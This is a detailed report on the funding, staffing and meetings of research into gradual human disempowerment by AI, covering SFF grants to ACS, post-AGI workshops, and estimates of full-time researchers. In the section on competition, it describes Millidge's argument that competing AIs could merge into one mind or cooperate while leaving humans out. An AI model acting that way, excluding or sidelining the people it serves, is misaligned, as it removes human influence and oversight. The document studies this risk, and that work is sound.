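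This procedure favours applicants with one very enthusiastic supporter. Suppose a donor lets three evaluators allocate $100,000 each. Two of them value every dollar for a think tank at 5 points and every dollar for a research group at 1 point. The third values every dollar for the research group at 9 points and every dollar for the think tank at 2. The think tank gets $200,000 and the research group gets $100,000. If the evaluators had averaged their scores, the think tank would have had 4 points and the research group about 3.7, so the think tank would have got all $300,000.

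SFF does use averages for a small part of the money. A simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", combines everyone's numbers with equal weight. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

The twelve human evaluators worked in three tracks, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Freedom Track is about avoiding concentrations of authority and using AI to make people freer, and the Fairness Track is about using AI to "empower the disempowered". Applicants could flag an application for either track or both, but any evaluator could recommend money for any eligible applicant. Evaluators recommended money outside their own tracks so often in 2025 that SFF considers the tracks less meaningful for that round. The Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, compared with the $2 million to $4 million SFF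 had expected. At least $2.17 million of that went to applicants who had not flagged their applications for the Freedom Track.

An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration. This is an advance that a separate group of trusted people can approve, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. SFF later subtracts the advance from the amount it recommends. If the advance was larger, the applicant keeps it and gets nothing more.

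Non-profit applicants must also either be charities or have a charity receive the money for them, so a researcher working entirely alone is ineligible. ACS receives its grants through Epistea, a Czech non-profit.

### Matching pledges

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, under which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises other donations by a deadline. The recipient chooses how much he pays for each dollar raised, from $0.25 to $4.

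ACS chose a rate of 1.5 for a pledge of up to $306,000, so it had to raise $204,000 by 31 December 2025 to claim the full amount. If it raised only $100,000, Tallinn would owe it $150,000. GovAI, Liam Patell's employer, chose the lowest rate, so it had to raise nearly $2.8 million by 30 September 2026 to claim all of its $696,000 pledge.

Applicants who accepted a pledge were rated higher, because the algorithm took into account the outside donations the pledge would require. SFF might therefore have recommended less than $706,000 for ACS if the group had asked for the full amount unconditionally.

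### Three evaluators and one group

The $706,000 recommended for ACS was about 2.1 per cent of the round's total. The three Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $689,000 of the ACS amount, or 98 per cent, and the Main Track evaluators for the other $17,000. The Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender added nothing.

The other nine evaluators did not necessarily think badly of ACS. Once someone else has funded a group's most useful work, a further dollar does less good, and an evaluator may prefer to spend it elsewhere. Still, the recommendation is mainly evidence of what three people thought, not of a consensus among funders that gradual disempowerment deserves more money.

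Excluding matching pledges, ACS's share was $400,000 of $24.62 million, or about 1.6 per cent. That $400,000 includes a $30,000 speculation grant that may have been a matching pledge, since some speculation grants were and SFF did not say which. The amount with no matching condition was therefore at least $370,000.

Searches found no statement from ACS or SFF about whether ACS met the match. ACS could therefore have received anywhere from about $370,000 to $706,000 from this round, assuming that Tallinn completed the grant. It advertised several research posts in October 2025, so it evidently expected to have money for salaries, but that money could have come from any source. The sum it needed for the match was modest for a group offering salaries of up to $300,000, and a single foundation could have provided it. Epistea's accounts for 2025 would probably show whether ACS met the match.

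The evaluators thought ACS could use still more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of how it would have distributed another $5 million or $15 million. A project under Epistea, probably ACS, would have received $50,000 from the additional $5 million or $190,000 from the additional $15 million. SFF published these figures for other donors to consider, and Tallinn did not offer the money.

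The recommendation was for general support, so all of it counts as dedicated money, although ACS could also spend it on the psychology of AI systems.

### New money or continued support

Tallinn had supported ACS since its foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 for the group in the first half of 2022. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) and *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) don't include ACS, but it appears again in every round from late 2023 to 2025. The totals for the first three rounds below are the amounts distributed, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The later totals are recommendations.

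| Round | For ACS | Round total | ACS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $425,000 | $8.06 million | 5.3% |
| 2022, second half | None listed | $10 million | 0% |
| 2023, first half | None listed | $21 million | 0% |
| 2023, second half | $243,500 | $18.78 million | 1.3% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $19.01 million | 0.3% |
| 2025, with pledges | $706,000 | $34.33 million | 2.1% |
| 2025, without pledges | $400,000 | $24.62 million | 1.6% |

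Only $12,000 of the late 2023 figure came from SFF's own evaluators. The other $231,500 came from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran at the same time with different evaluators. SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed had decided, to avoid giving anyone too much, so its $12,000 added to a grant ACS was already getting. The same list has $27,000 for an "Acs Base Rate Forecast", which probably went to someone with the surname Acs, since the list names many other small projects after a person.

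The 2025 recommendation continued the same donor's support for ACS. It was eleven times the 2024 figure and nearly equal to the $732,500 recommended for ACS in all earlier rounds combined. However, the part that didn't depend on matching was slightly smaller than the 2022 grant that helped to start the group.

*Gradual Disempowerment* came out between the 2024 and 2025 rounds and may explain the increase. The Freedom Track provides some evidence for this. It recommended $12,000 for ACS in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and $689,000 in 2025. New evaluators don't fully explain the change, because the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson were two of the track's three evaluators in both years. The track also had more money to allocate in 2025, but that doesn't fully explain the change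 either, because ACS's share of the money rose from 0.4 per cent to 4.9 per cent.

Other explanations are possible. ACS may have asked for much more in 2025, perhaps because it wanted to hire. The third evaluator, who was anonymous in both years, may have been a different person with a high opinion of the group. The matching pledge also improved ACS's evaluation. SFF does not publish individual evaluators' numbers or reasons, so the paper's effect on the recommendation is plausible but unconfirmed.

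Deger Turan, one of the paper's co-authors, was an evaluator in the 2024 Main Track. That track recommended no funding for ACS or for the AI Objectives Institute, one of the two organisations where he worked. The institute's $538,000 that year came from the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

### Other organisations with a connection

Five more organisations on the 2025 list had employed a co-author of the paper or someone who spoke at the Vancouver workshop in July. SFF recommended about $2.03 million for them in total, all as general support.

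| Organisation | Person | Recommended | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Liam Patell | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Metaculus | Deger Turan | $750,000 | None |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Aviv Ovadya | $195,000 | None |
| Foresight Institute, which runs Existential Hope | Beatrice Erkers | $175,000 | None |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Ryan Lowe | $149,000 | None |

This funding is only indirectly related to gradual disempowerment, so the total is a very poor measure of spending on the topic. Without GovAI's pledge, the total is about $1.33 million. Even that is a very loose upper bound, because the money pays for everything the remaining organisations do, and Metaculus, for example, mostly runs a forecasting website.

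Earlier grants are another reason for caution. SFF recommended $145,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute in 2024, before the paper existed, and only $4,000 more a year later. The AI Objectives Institute received large recommendations in 2023 and 2024 but was not on the 2025 list. Evaluators evidently had other reasons for supporting or dropping these organisations.

The total also depends on which connections count. SFF recommended $1,014,000, all but $20,000 of it as a matching pledge, for PIBBSS, the fellowship programme that Nora Ammann built up. The table leaves PIBBSS out because the paper lists Ammann's affiliation as the British agency ARIA, but including it would raise the total by half. SFF also recommended $101,000 for a group at the University of Toronto, where David Duvenaud works, but the money was for Zhijing Jin's laboratory. Another $311,000 was recommended for the Oxford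 Martin AI Governance Initiative. Fazl Barez, who spoke in Vancouver, is at Oxford, and if he works for the initiative, the table should include that sum too.

None of these choices affects the ACS figure. They matter only if someone adds the adjacent grants to it and describes the total, about $2.7 million, as funding for gradual disempowerment research. Most of that total would be for other work, and over a third would depend on donations that the recipients still had to raise.

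### The 2026 round

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds. It estimated $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Applications for all three closed on 22 April. SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and distribute the money by the end of the year, but a search in early October did not find the recommendations. ACS had to apply again to receive more funding, and past support does not guarantee a new recommendation.

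A researcher on gradual disempowerment could have applied to any of the three tracks. The Freedom Track's focus on authority in governments and corporations fits a study of states that no longer need their citizens. But its wording, like that of Longview's call, mostly suggests the more familiar danger of concentrated power.

SFF also opened a separate round on "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", estimated at $2 million to $4 million. The round's organisers worry that AI could entirely replace the human species, and they hope that people with enhanced intelligence could "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". The round addresses much the same problem as the January 2025 paper, since people who kept up with AI would still be useful to firms and states. In his Vancouver keynote, Joe Carlsmith assumed that human workers could not keep up in the long run, in which case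 enhancement would at best delay disempowerment.

The round was for technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. Economic research on tax revenue would probably not have been funded, but a philosopher could have proposed studying whether competition would force people to enhance themselves and whether those who refused would lose their influence first. SFF expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026 and distribute the money by the end of March 2027.

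## The San Diego workshop and the meetings of 2026

David Duvenaud, Jan Kulveit, Stephen Casper and Maria Kostylew held a second workshop, Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, less than five months after the Vancouver workshop. It overlapped with the first day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but participants didn't need to register for NeurIPS. Entry was free but by invitation only.

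Duvenaud and colleagues based the workshop on the assumptions that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align it. The second assumption excludes a takeover by rogue AI, so any harm to people would have to come from markets, governments or culture. The organisers asked how to redistribute economic power in a way that would last politically, what happens to culture when AI companions and AI art are more compelling than human ones, and how people could stay involved in government once machines do the work better and more cheaply.

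The final programme does not seem to be public. A draft from late October listed nine speakers. It did not include the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT and the Future of Life Institute, who had been in an earlier line-up in Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. Transcripts exist for two of the nine, Anton Korinek and Beren Millidge, and Raymond Douglas credited a third, Anna Yelizarova, with one of the lessons he took from the day. The draft is the only source for the other six. It listed Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on resisting disempowerment, and Deger Turan, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, on "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control", among others.

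### Wages against the price of food

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, began his talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with a history of which resources have been scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and workers were plentiful, so landowners were powerful and most people lived near subsistence. Machines then made human labour the scarce resource. Living standards in advanced countries have risen about twentyfold since, which Korinek attributes to that scarcity. If a company can get more labour by building another server farm or robot, people are no longer scarce, and competition pushes a worker's wage towards the cost of the machine that can replace her.

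Wages might rise for a long time before they fall. AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because a growing economy still needs them. In a simulation Korinek showed, workers received almost all the early gains, but their wages collapsed once machines did about 80 per cent of tasks. He stressed that this threshold came from one set of assumptions. The general pattern is still a problem for anyone who expects people to notice gradual disempowerment in time, since a finance minister watching wages would see good news until quite late. Employment figures might be no better as a warning. Most people have to work at whatever wage they can get, so Korinek expects a fall in demand for labour to show up mainly as lower pay.

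He also wanted people to ask how prices change relative to wages, instead of whether AI will make things cheaper. Suppose a van driver earns 100 a day and spends 30 on food and heating. Twenty years later, furniture costs a twentieth of what it did, and food and heating cost half as much, or 15 a day. Her wage has fallen to 10 a day, because that is what a self-driving van costs to run. Everything she buys is cheaper, but she can no longer afford food and heating.

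Korinek thinks something like this is likely, because wages will probably fall faster than energy prices and food takes a lot of energy to produce. Both trends are uncertain. He mentioned fusion power as a reason energy might not be the next bottleneck, and very cheap energy would help the driver a lot. It would also take time for AI to replace her. He estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely mental work, and automating the rest would require building robots.

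Korinek argued that an economy can run without human customers, in reply to the common objection that companies will always need them. A chip maker can sell to a robot maker and spend the proceeds on robots for its own factories, and both can grow without selling anything to a person. If he is right, firms could stop depending on people as customers as well as workers.

Governments would have to change what they tax, and Korinek expects them to move from labour to consumption and eventually to the accumulation of AI capital. That would keep them solvent, but it would not restore their financial reason to look after people who no longer work.

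### The cost of a global basic income

Yelizarova spoke about what a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would involve. She works at the Windfall Trust and also spoke in Vancouver. Her essay *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system to share the wealth from AI if work stops providing people with an income. Douglas left San Diego struck by how "*enormously* expensive" a proper global UBI would be. A reader asked him for the calculation, but neither it nor a transcript of the talk appears to be public.

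Paying $1,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost roughly $8.2 trillion, more than the United States federal government spends in a year and about forty times what rich countries give in development aid. Yet $1,000 a year is far too little to live on in most rich countries.

One reader argued that the cost would hardly matter, because advanced AI would create so much wealth that 1 per cent of the AI companies could support everyone well, and everything would become much cheaper too. But for 1 per cent of the companies' profits to cover $8.2 trillion, total profits would have to be $820 trillion, about seven times what the world produced in 2025. Falling prices wouldn't add to the gain in wealth because, as Korinek explained, halving all prices and doubling productivity are two descriptions of the same change.

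The reader could still be right eventually. An economy that grew by 20 per cent a year would be seven times its present size in under eleven years, and a 10 per cent stake would need only a tenth of the profits. Douglas accepted that a UBI might cost only a small share of a future economy, but he was concerned about how to get there, because a UBI requires huge taxes, huge growth or both. If governments set it up early, it has to survive the upheaval that follows, but if they wait until people need it, the recipients may no longer be able to insist on it.

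### Whether competition makes AIs kind

In his Vancouver keynote, Joe Carlsmith had worried that good values would lose to agents that only want to grow. Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, was more hopeful about competition in his San Diego keynote, which he published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He considered a future in which no single AI takes over and perhaps trillions of AIs compete.

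His first evidence was plankton. There are a great many species of them, even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason no single species has replaced the others is that when one becomes common, others gain by evolving to counter it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Millidge argued that human values also came from competition. People who worked together beat people who fought alone, so affection and loyalty spread. Anger helped too, because it made people punish cheats. Many mammals have similar drives, which suggests to him that these values are not unique to humans and that a society of AIs might develop its own version of them.

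This only works if the agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, can communicate, can remember who cheated, and are limited in how well they can calculate. The last condition matters because people follow the rule "don't steal" when it is too hard to work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could easily work this out would not need the rule, and would cooperate only as long as it benefited from doing so.

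Millidge acknowledged that AIs might fail several of these conditions, but they might also cooperate far better than people do. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer more land had to trust a general who might overthrow him, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge thought the difficulty of controlling subordinates had kept empires from growing forever. Without that difficulty, AIs might merge into much larger minds and perhaps eventually into one, the outcome his argument had set aside at the start.

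Readers of the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, were mostly worried about who would benefit. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world with only companies in it would be dead. Another distinguished friends who care about each other from allies who cooperate only while it is useful, and saw no value in such alliances for their own sake. A third observed that people had developed these values among others of similar power, and had not treated other animals well.

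A small example supports the third reader's view. Ten groups of AIs compete. The strongest has 30 units of economic and military power, and the other nine have 8 each, so the nine can restrain the strongest with their combined 72 units. Humans have 1 unit. The nine would win with or without humans, so they have no reason to offer humans anything.

Millidge largely conceded the point. He replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. In the talk he had suggested connecting human brains directly to the AI economy so that people would have a place in it, though the technology for this barely exists. His argument is a good reply to the claim that competition must destroy every value, but it gives little reason to expect that people will be protected once they have nothing to contribute.

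### Converging views, and nobody's job

Douglas wrote soon afterwards that nobody had good answers about how the world could be nice for people after AGI, but he felt that, compared with Vancouver, the participants were "beginning to converge on certain useful perspectives and angles of attack". He did not say which perspectives he meant. He separately listed some concrete lessons from the day: the cost of a UBI, Korinek's point about relative prices, and Millidge's claim that many animals share human values.

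The participants disagreed about the workshop's premise. Douglas described one camp that thought alignment was easy and wanted to solve the remaining problems, and another that thought alignment was hard and hoped that discussing the aftermath of AGI would persuade people to halt its development altogether. He found the tension between them productive.

Another attendee was less impressed, and replied to Douglas that there had been "fairly little specific, technical discussion" of the economics and politics of life after AGI. He put this down mostly to "it not being anyone's job to think about these questions", and only partly to their difficulty.

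Korinek and Yelizarova are exceptions. Korinek studies the economics of AI for a living, and his talk drew on several models he had published. But most people on the draft programme had an employer with other priorities, and there is no clear sign that the vacancies closest to this subject, at Google DeepMind, led to hires. This fits the attendee's remark. If he is right, paying a few people to work out the details between workshops will help more than holding another workshop.

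Douglas also noticed that people became less pessimistic mainly from seeing others work hard on the problem, and more pessimistic mainly from thinking about it themselves. A reader found this odd, because effort is only reassuring if it tends to succeed. After Vancouver, Duvenaud had worried that the workshops would give the impression that experts had the problem under control. Douglas's observation suggests that they gave this impression even to people who had spent a day hearing that nobody had it under control.

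### Two days in Berkeley

The third workshop went back to the name Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria. The organisers scheduled it for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. It was a day longer than either earlier workshop and wasn't attached to a machine learning conference. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists ten speakers, one of them tentative.

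Politics and economics were now a single theme, which included whether any equilibrium preserves human values that don't help anyone compete. The second theme was cultural and moral change. The third was the role of AI itself: how AIs will think of themselves, what will shape their dispositions, and how they might act as independent participants in the economy. Earlier workshops had mostly treated AI as the cause of the problem. Douglas's writing had moved in the same direction since February.

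Some of the announced talks seem to fill gaps left by the earlier workshops. Duvenaud had complained that nobody could describe a plausible future in which human interests survive, and Paul Christiano planned to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future". Sean Lavelle planned to discuss AGI and military instability, which could undermine the kind of bargain between two states that Liam Patell had described in Vancouver. David Krueger, another co-author of the January 2025 paper, planned to cover the mechanics of pausing AGI, as a way to avoid the situation the series was set up to discuss.

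Searches found no recordings, summary or attendance figure for the Berkeley meeting. The available evidence therefore shows only what the organisers planned, and outsiders cannot judge whether the convergence Douglas saw in San Diego went any further.

### Other meetings about life after AGI

The term "post-AGI" also spread to events run by other organisers. On 26 April 2026, the machine learning conference ICLR hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on science and society after AGI. P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) asked which research would remain relevant once AGI was widely available, how human insight could keep pace with automated research, and how people could oversee science that machines carry out.

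The Rio workshop was about the future of research as an activity. This overlaps a little with gradual disempowerment, since scientists could lose influence over science much as officials could lose it over a ministry. In the invited talks, Sohl-Dickstein (2026) addressed early-career scientists in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, and Clune (2026) spoke on technical methods in *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models*. None of the workshop's organisers had organised the Vancouver or San Diego meetings, but the schedule in ICLR's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) lists paper presentations by Fazl Barez, who spoke in Vancouver, and Alex Tamkin, who was on San Diego's draft programme.

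The Foresight Institute, whose grants were open to some of this research, planned a workshop in Seoul to coincide with ICML in July 2026. Foresight Institute's *After AGI* (2026) invited about 50 researchers to consider how powerful AI could benefit everyone. They would discuss scientific infrastructure, democracy, the distribution of wealth, and visions of a good future, then vote on which directions were most urgent, tractable and neglected. Foresight planned to publish the result as a map of the gaps.

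Two of these four subjects, democracy and distribution, are close to gradual disempowerment. But the emphasis was on obtaining benefits, and a society could have excellent medicine and plenty of money while its citizens had no say. An earlier version of the invitation, Foresight Institute's *2026 After AGI* (2026), defined AGI more narrowly, as AI that can do essentially everything a person can do from a computer. By Korinek's estimate, such AI would still leave people doing part of most work in the economy.

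Foresight co-hosted a meeting in Seoul on 5 July with a different title and a narrower subject than the planned workshop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes a gathering of roughly fifty people, supported by the Future of Life Institute, to discuss how AI could strengthen democracy. The meeting may have been the planned workshop under a new name, or Foresight may have held two separate events.

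The participants heard about tools already in use. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party founded in 2025, lets citizens describe a problem to a chatbot, which drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. A proposal with enough support may go to the legislature. Team Mirai won eleven seats in Japan's lower house in February 2026. Many of its bills so far have been small and uncontroversial, such as offering a vaccine to men as well as women. The party takes no position on divisive questions and puts them to a direct vote.

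The day ended with a poll in which 57 people voted on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail once they face real political incentives. This is striking because the group included people who build such tools, but it is an opinion they had not tested.

In a public conversation about those incentives, Duvenaud put the odds that things go well at about one in five. Someone from the Cooperative AI Foundation asked why anyone should believe his prediction when every earlier Malthusian prediction had been wrong. Korinek's talk provides a possible answer. In his account, most people did live near subsistence until the Industrial Revolution, and escaped because their labour became scarce. If so, the past two centuries are a weak guide to what happens when labour stops being scarce.

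### Whether the meetings grew

The Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley workshops were directly about whether people keep their influence. The July meeting in Seoul was about their political influence specifically, while the Rio event overlapped with the others mainly in vocabulary.

| Meeting | Date | Length | Speakers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 14 July 2025 | 1 day | 13 | Not published |
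| San Diego | 3 December 2025 | 1 day | 9 announced | Not published |
| Rio de Janeiro (ICLR) | 26 April 2026 | 1 day | At least 4 invited | Not published |
| Berkeley | 23–24 May 2026 | 2 days | 10 announced | Not published |
| Seoul (Supercooperation) | 5 July 2026 | 1 day | No full list published | About 50 |

The organisers of the main series held or planned a workshop roughly every five or six months. The third was longer than the others, but the number of speakers did not rise. The organisers have published neither attendance figures nor the number of applications, so it is unclear whether the audience grew. Applications would be a better measure of interest than attendance, which partly depends on how many people the organisers chose to invite.

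The announced programmes for Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley list 31 different people for 32 speaking places, with only Yelizarova appearing twice. This could mean that more researchers are taking the subject seriously, but it also means that hardly anyone returned to report what they had done since the last workshop.

The day after the Seoul meeting, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI held an alignment workshop in the same city, which allows a rough comparison with AI safety more generally. According to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), nearly 200 people attended the workshop, about four times as many as attended the meeting.

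## How much money and how many people moved

The only published figure for dedicated funding in 2025 is the $706,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for ACS, Jan Kulveit's group in Prague. AI safety funders together gave roughly half a billion dollars that year. The people who worked on gradual disempowerment probably amounted to two to five full-time equivalents (FTEs), and universities and other employers were already paying several of them.

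### What funders offered, recommended and paid

Grants come out of the money offered, so adding an offer to its grants would count the same money twice. The table's figures can therefore be added within a column but not across a row.

| Money | Offered in open calls | Recommended, awarded or pledged | Shown to have reached recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, 2025 | None | $706,000 | None, though all of it may have |
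| Adjacent, 2025 | None | $2.03 million | At least $210,000 |
| Eligible, 2025 | $55–87 million | $31.6 million and £27 million | Not published |
| Dedicated, 2026 | None | $130,000, plus any new grant to ACS | Not published |
| Adjacent, 2026 | None | Not known | Not known |
| Eligible, 2026 | $31–334 million | $63.1 million | Not published |

The 2025 figure for dedicated funding is all for ACS. It includes a matching pledge of $306,000, so ACS received between $400,000 and $706,000 if Jaan Tallinn completed the grant. The lower amount assumes that the group's $30,000 advance had no matching condition. The grant was for general support, and one of the three research roles that ACS advertised that October concerned gradual disempowerment. If ACS spent the grant in the same proportion, a third of it, or $133,000 to $235,000, went to that subject. ACS doesn't seem to have published a spending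 breakdown that would confirm this.

The $2.03 million of adjacent money is what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for the five organisations that had employed a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* or a speaker at the Vancouver workshop. SFF also recommended $289,000 for MATS, which hosted Gideon Futerman's project, and $103,000 for Forethought, which interviewed Raymond Douglas about the paper. A looser definition that also counted MATS, Forethought, PIBBSS and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would raise the adjacent total to $3.74 million and reduce the eligible money by $1.71 million.

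At least $210,000 of the adjacent money must already have arrived. Four of the five organisations had no matching pledge and had won advances totalling $265,000 before the round ended. Only about $50,000 of such advances was still unpaid across the entire round.

Three sources of eligible money for 2025 total about $55 million to $66 million: Open Philanthropy's technical call ($40 million), the Foresight Institute's grants ($4.5 million to $5.5 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, which the fund had estimated at $10 million to $20 million. The upper figure rises to $87 million with the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship (up to $1.5 million) and the initial £15 million (about $20 million) for Britain's Alignment Project. It is doubtful whether the Alignment Project should be included, because its terms left so little room for the subject. These figures exclude two other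 calls that stated no total and the Future of Life Institute's call on power concentration, which closed in 2024.

The $31.6 million in the next column is the SFF round minus the grants to ACS and the five adjacent organisations. The £27 million is the Alignment Project's funding after UK AISI announced another £12 million alongside the first 60 awards. The awards came in February 2026, but the table lists them with the 2025 call to avoid counting them twice.

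The known dedicated funding for 2026 is $130,000, which the organisers of the Cape Town fellowship had secured or been promised when they appealed for more. Two people built Habermolt, the project closest to gradual disempowerment. Together they account for about $41,000 at the organisers' estimated cost per fellow.

SFF published its 2026 recommendations on 30 September, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders last updated on 1 November. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a second funder, and the main round reached $63.13 million. The Freedom Track, whose evaluators had been responsible for nearly all of ACS's money a year earlier, recommended $31.22 million, compared with the $2 million to $4 million SFF had expected. If ACS received the same share of that track as in 2025, it would get about $1.5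 million. Manifund's summary doesn't mention ACS, so this estimate only indicates how much the 2026 figure could change.

Two funds that opened in late summer describe their remits in terms closer to gradual disempowerment than any funder used in 2025. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, whose subjects include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. It accepts proposals of one to three pages from people at any career stage, which would suit a political economist who has an idea but doesn't belong to an organisation. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, includes "post-AGI governance" in its remit. Manifund expects the GTR fund to give about $10 million in 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund about $4 million.

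The bottom of the eligible range, $31 million, is the sum of those two funds, Foresight's $3 million, and SFF's low estimate of $14 million for its main round. The top uses SFF's higher estimate and adds calls that fit less well or are not specifically aimed at the subject. These include $45 million from Lightcone Commons, a new programme modelled on SFF's process, and the $200 million Anthropic committed to research on the economics of AI. Without Anthropic's money, the top would be $134 million. Neither figure includes Longview's call on extreme power concentration, probably the best fit of all, because Longview gave no total for it.

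### New money and old work

Tallinn had supported ACS since 2022, and the size of the 2025 increase depends on which earlier years it is compared with. The 2025 recommendation was $642,000 more than the 2024 one, which was unusually small. His support averaged about $244,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. If ACS did not raise the matching funds in 2025 and received $400,000, the increase over that average was only $156,000.

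ACS's subject was also partly new. The post of Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow had no earlier equivalent, but Kulveit had studied the relationship between people and the organisations they belong to since 2022. His MATS biography still describes his research as complex systems of humans and AIs and theories of "cooperation and kindness across scales". The January 2025 paper grew out of that work, so the work was not just relabelled, but a grant to ACS in 2025 still paid partly for research the group would have done anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also run the Freedom Track in 2024, so it did not create the track in response to the paper.

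There is even less sign of new money for the subject at the adjacent organisations. GovAI and Metaculus had large programmes on other topics before anyone used the phrase "gradual disempowerment", and SFF's recommendation for the Meaning Alignment Institute barely changed between years. MATS would have given Futerman's place to someone else if he had not applied, so his summer moved labour from other AI safety research. David Duvenaud and David Krueger likewise moved some of their own time to the subject while on their existing university salaries.

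The Cape Town fellowship was new, but most of it was about cooperation between AI agents. The Transformative AI Fund replaced a fund that gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. Beckers's commitment is probably the largest addition to the funding available for this work from outside the AI companies, but it is too recent to have shown results. Neither fund is known to have made a grant for research on gradual disempowerment.

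### Counting people by their time

No employer has published staff hours for this subject, so the ranges below rely on assumptions about how people divided their time.

| Source of labour | FTEs in 2025 | FTEs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACS researchers, including Raymond Douglas | 0.5–2 | 0.5–3 |
| Professors and their students | 0.4–3 | 0.4–3 |
| Fellows | 0.25–0.6 | 0–3.5 |
| Staff of other organisations | 0–1 | 0–2 |
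| Total | About 1–7 | About 1–12 |

The low figure for ACS assumes that Kulveit and Douglas each spent a quarter of the year on gradual disempowerment. The high figure for 2025 assumes three-quarters each, plus half an FTE from colleagues. In 2026 the group may also have had the fellow it advertised for. If a researcher costs ACS $150,000 a year with overheads, the 2025 recommendation would pay for 2.7 to 4.7 people across all the group's subjects, which fits the upper part of the range better than the lower.

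Professors' time is harder to measure because nobody records how much of it goes to a particular problem. The table includes between a fifth and a half of Duvenaud's and Krueger's time, plus up to two FTEs of students and assistants. There is no evidence for those two FTEs, which make up most of the upper figure.

The 2025 range for fellows starts with Futerman's summer and allows for a possible extension in the autumn. The high figure for 2026 includes all ten Cape Town fellows, though they certainly did not all work on the subject, and assumes that Douglas and Duvenaud took four fellows for the MATS programme that began in September. The last row allows for one or two people at Google DeepMind now studying how AGI affects society, though there is no sign that the company filled those posts.

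The rows are probably not all at their upper limits, so two to five FTEs seems a reasonable estimate for either year. The 2026 figure may be higher, but mainly because more fellowships were open to the subject.

These figures exclude workshop attendance. If sixty people had attended each day of the Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley workshops, they would have put in 240 working days, or about 1.1 FTEs over two years. Adding 180 attendees to a headcount would make the same effort look like a medium-sized research field.

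### Comparison with the rest of AI safety

80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that tens work on each of many other AI risks. Gradual disempowerment also has tens of people, since about forty wrote the paper, belonged to ACS, appeared on a workshop programme or held a fellowship clearly on the subject. Most of them spent only a few days or weeks on it, so together they amount to fewer than five full-time equivalents. The other risks with tens of people may also have far fewer full-time equivalents, so gradual disempowerment is not necessarily smaller than they are.

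A yearly review of technical AI safety estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on individual research agendas. The latest edition covers the twelve months to November 2025. Its researchers went through papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter, using only public information and spending about two hours on each entry. They also asked specialists for comments. The estimates are informed guesses rather than counts of staff, with ranges often as wide as 1–10 or 10–100. The ranges can't be added up because people can appear under several agendas.

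The review estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on reverse-engineering neural networks and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, another way of interpreting what happens inside a model. Several theoretical agendas have 1 to 10, and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents has 3. By this measure, gradual disempowerment research was about as large in 2025 as one of the smaller theoretical agendas.

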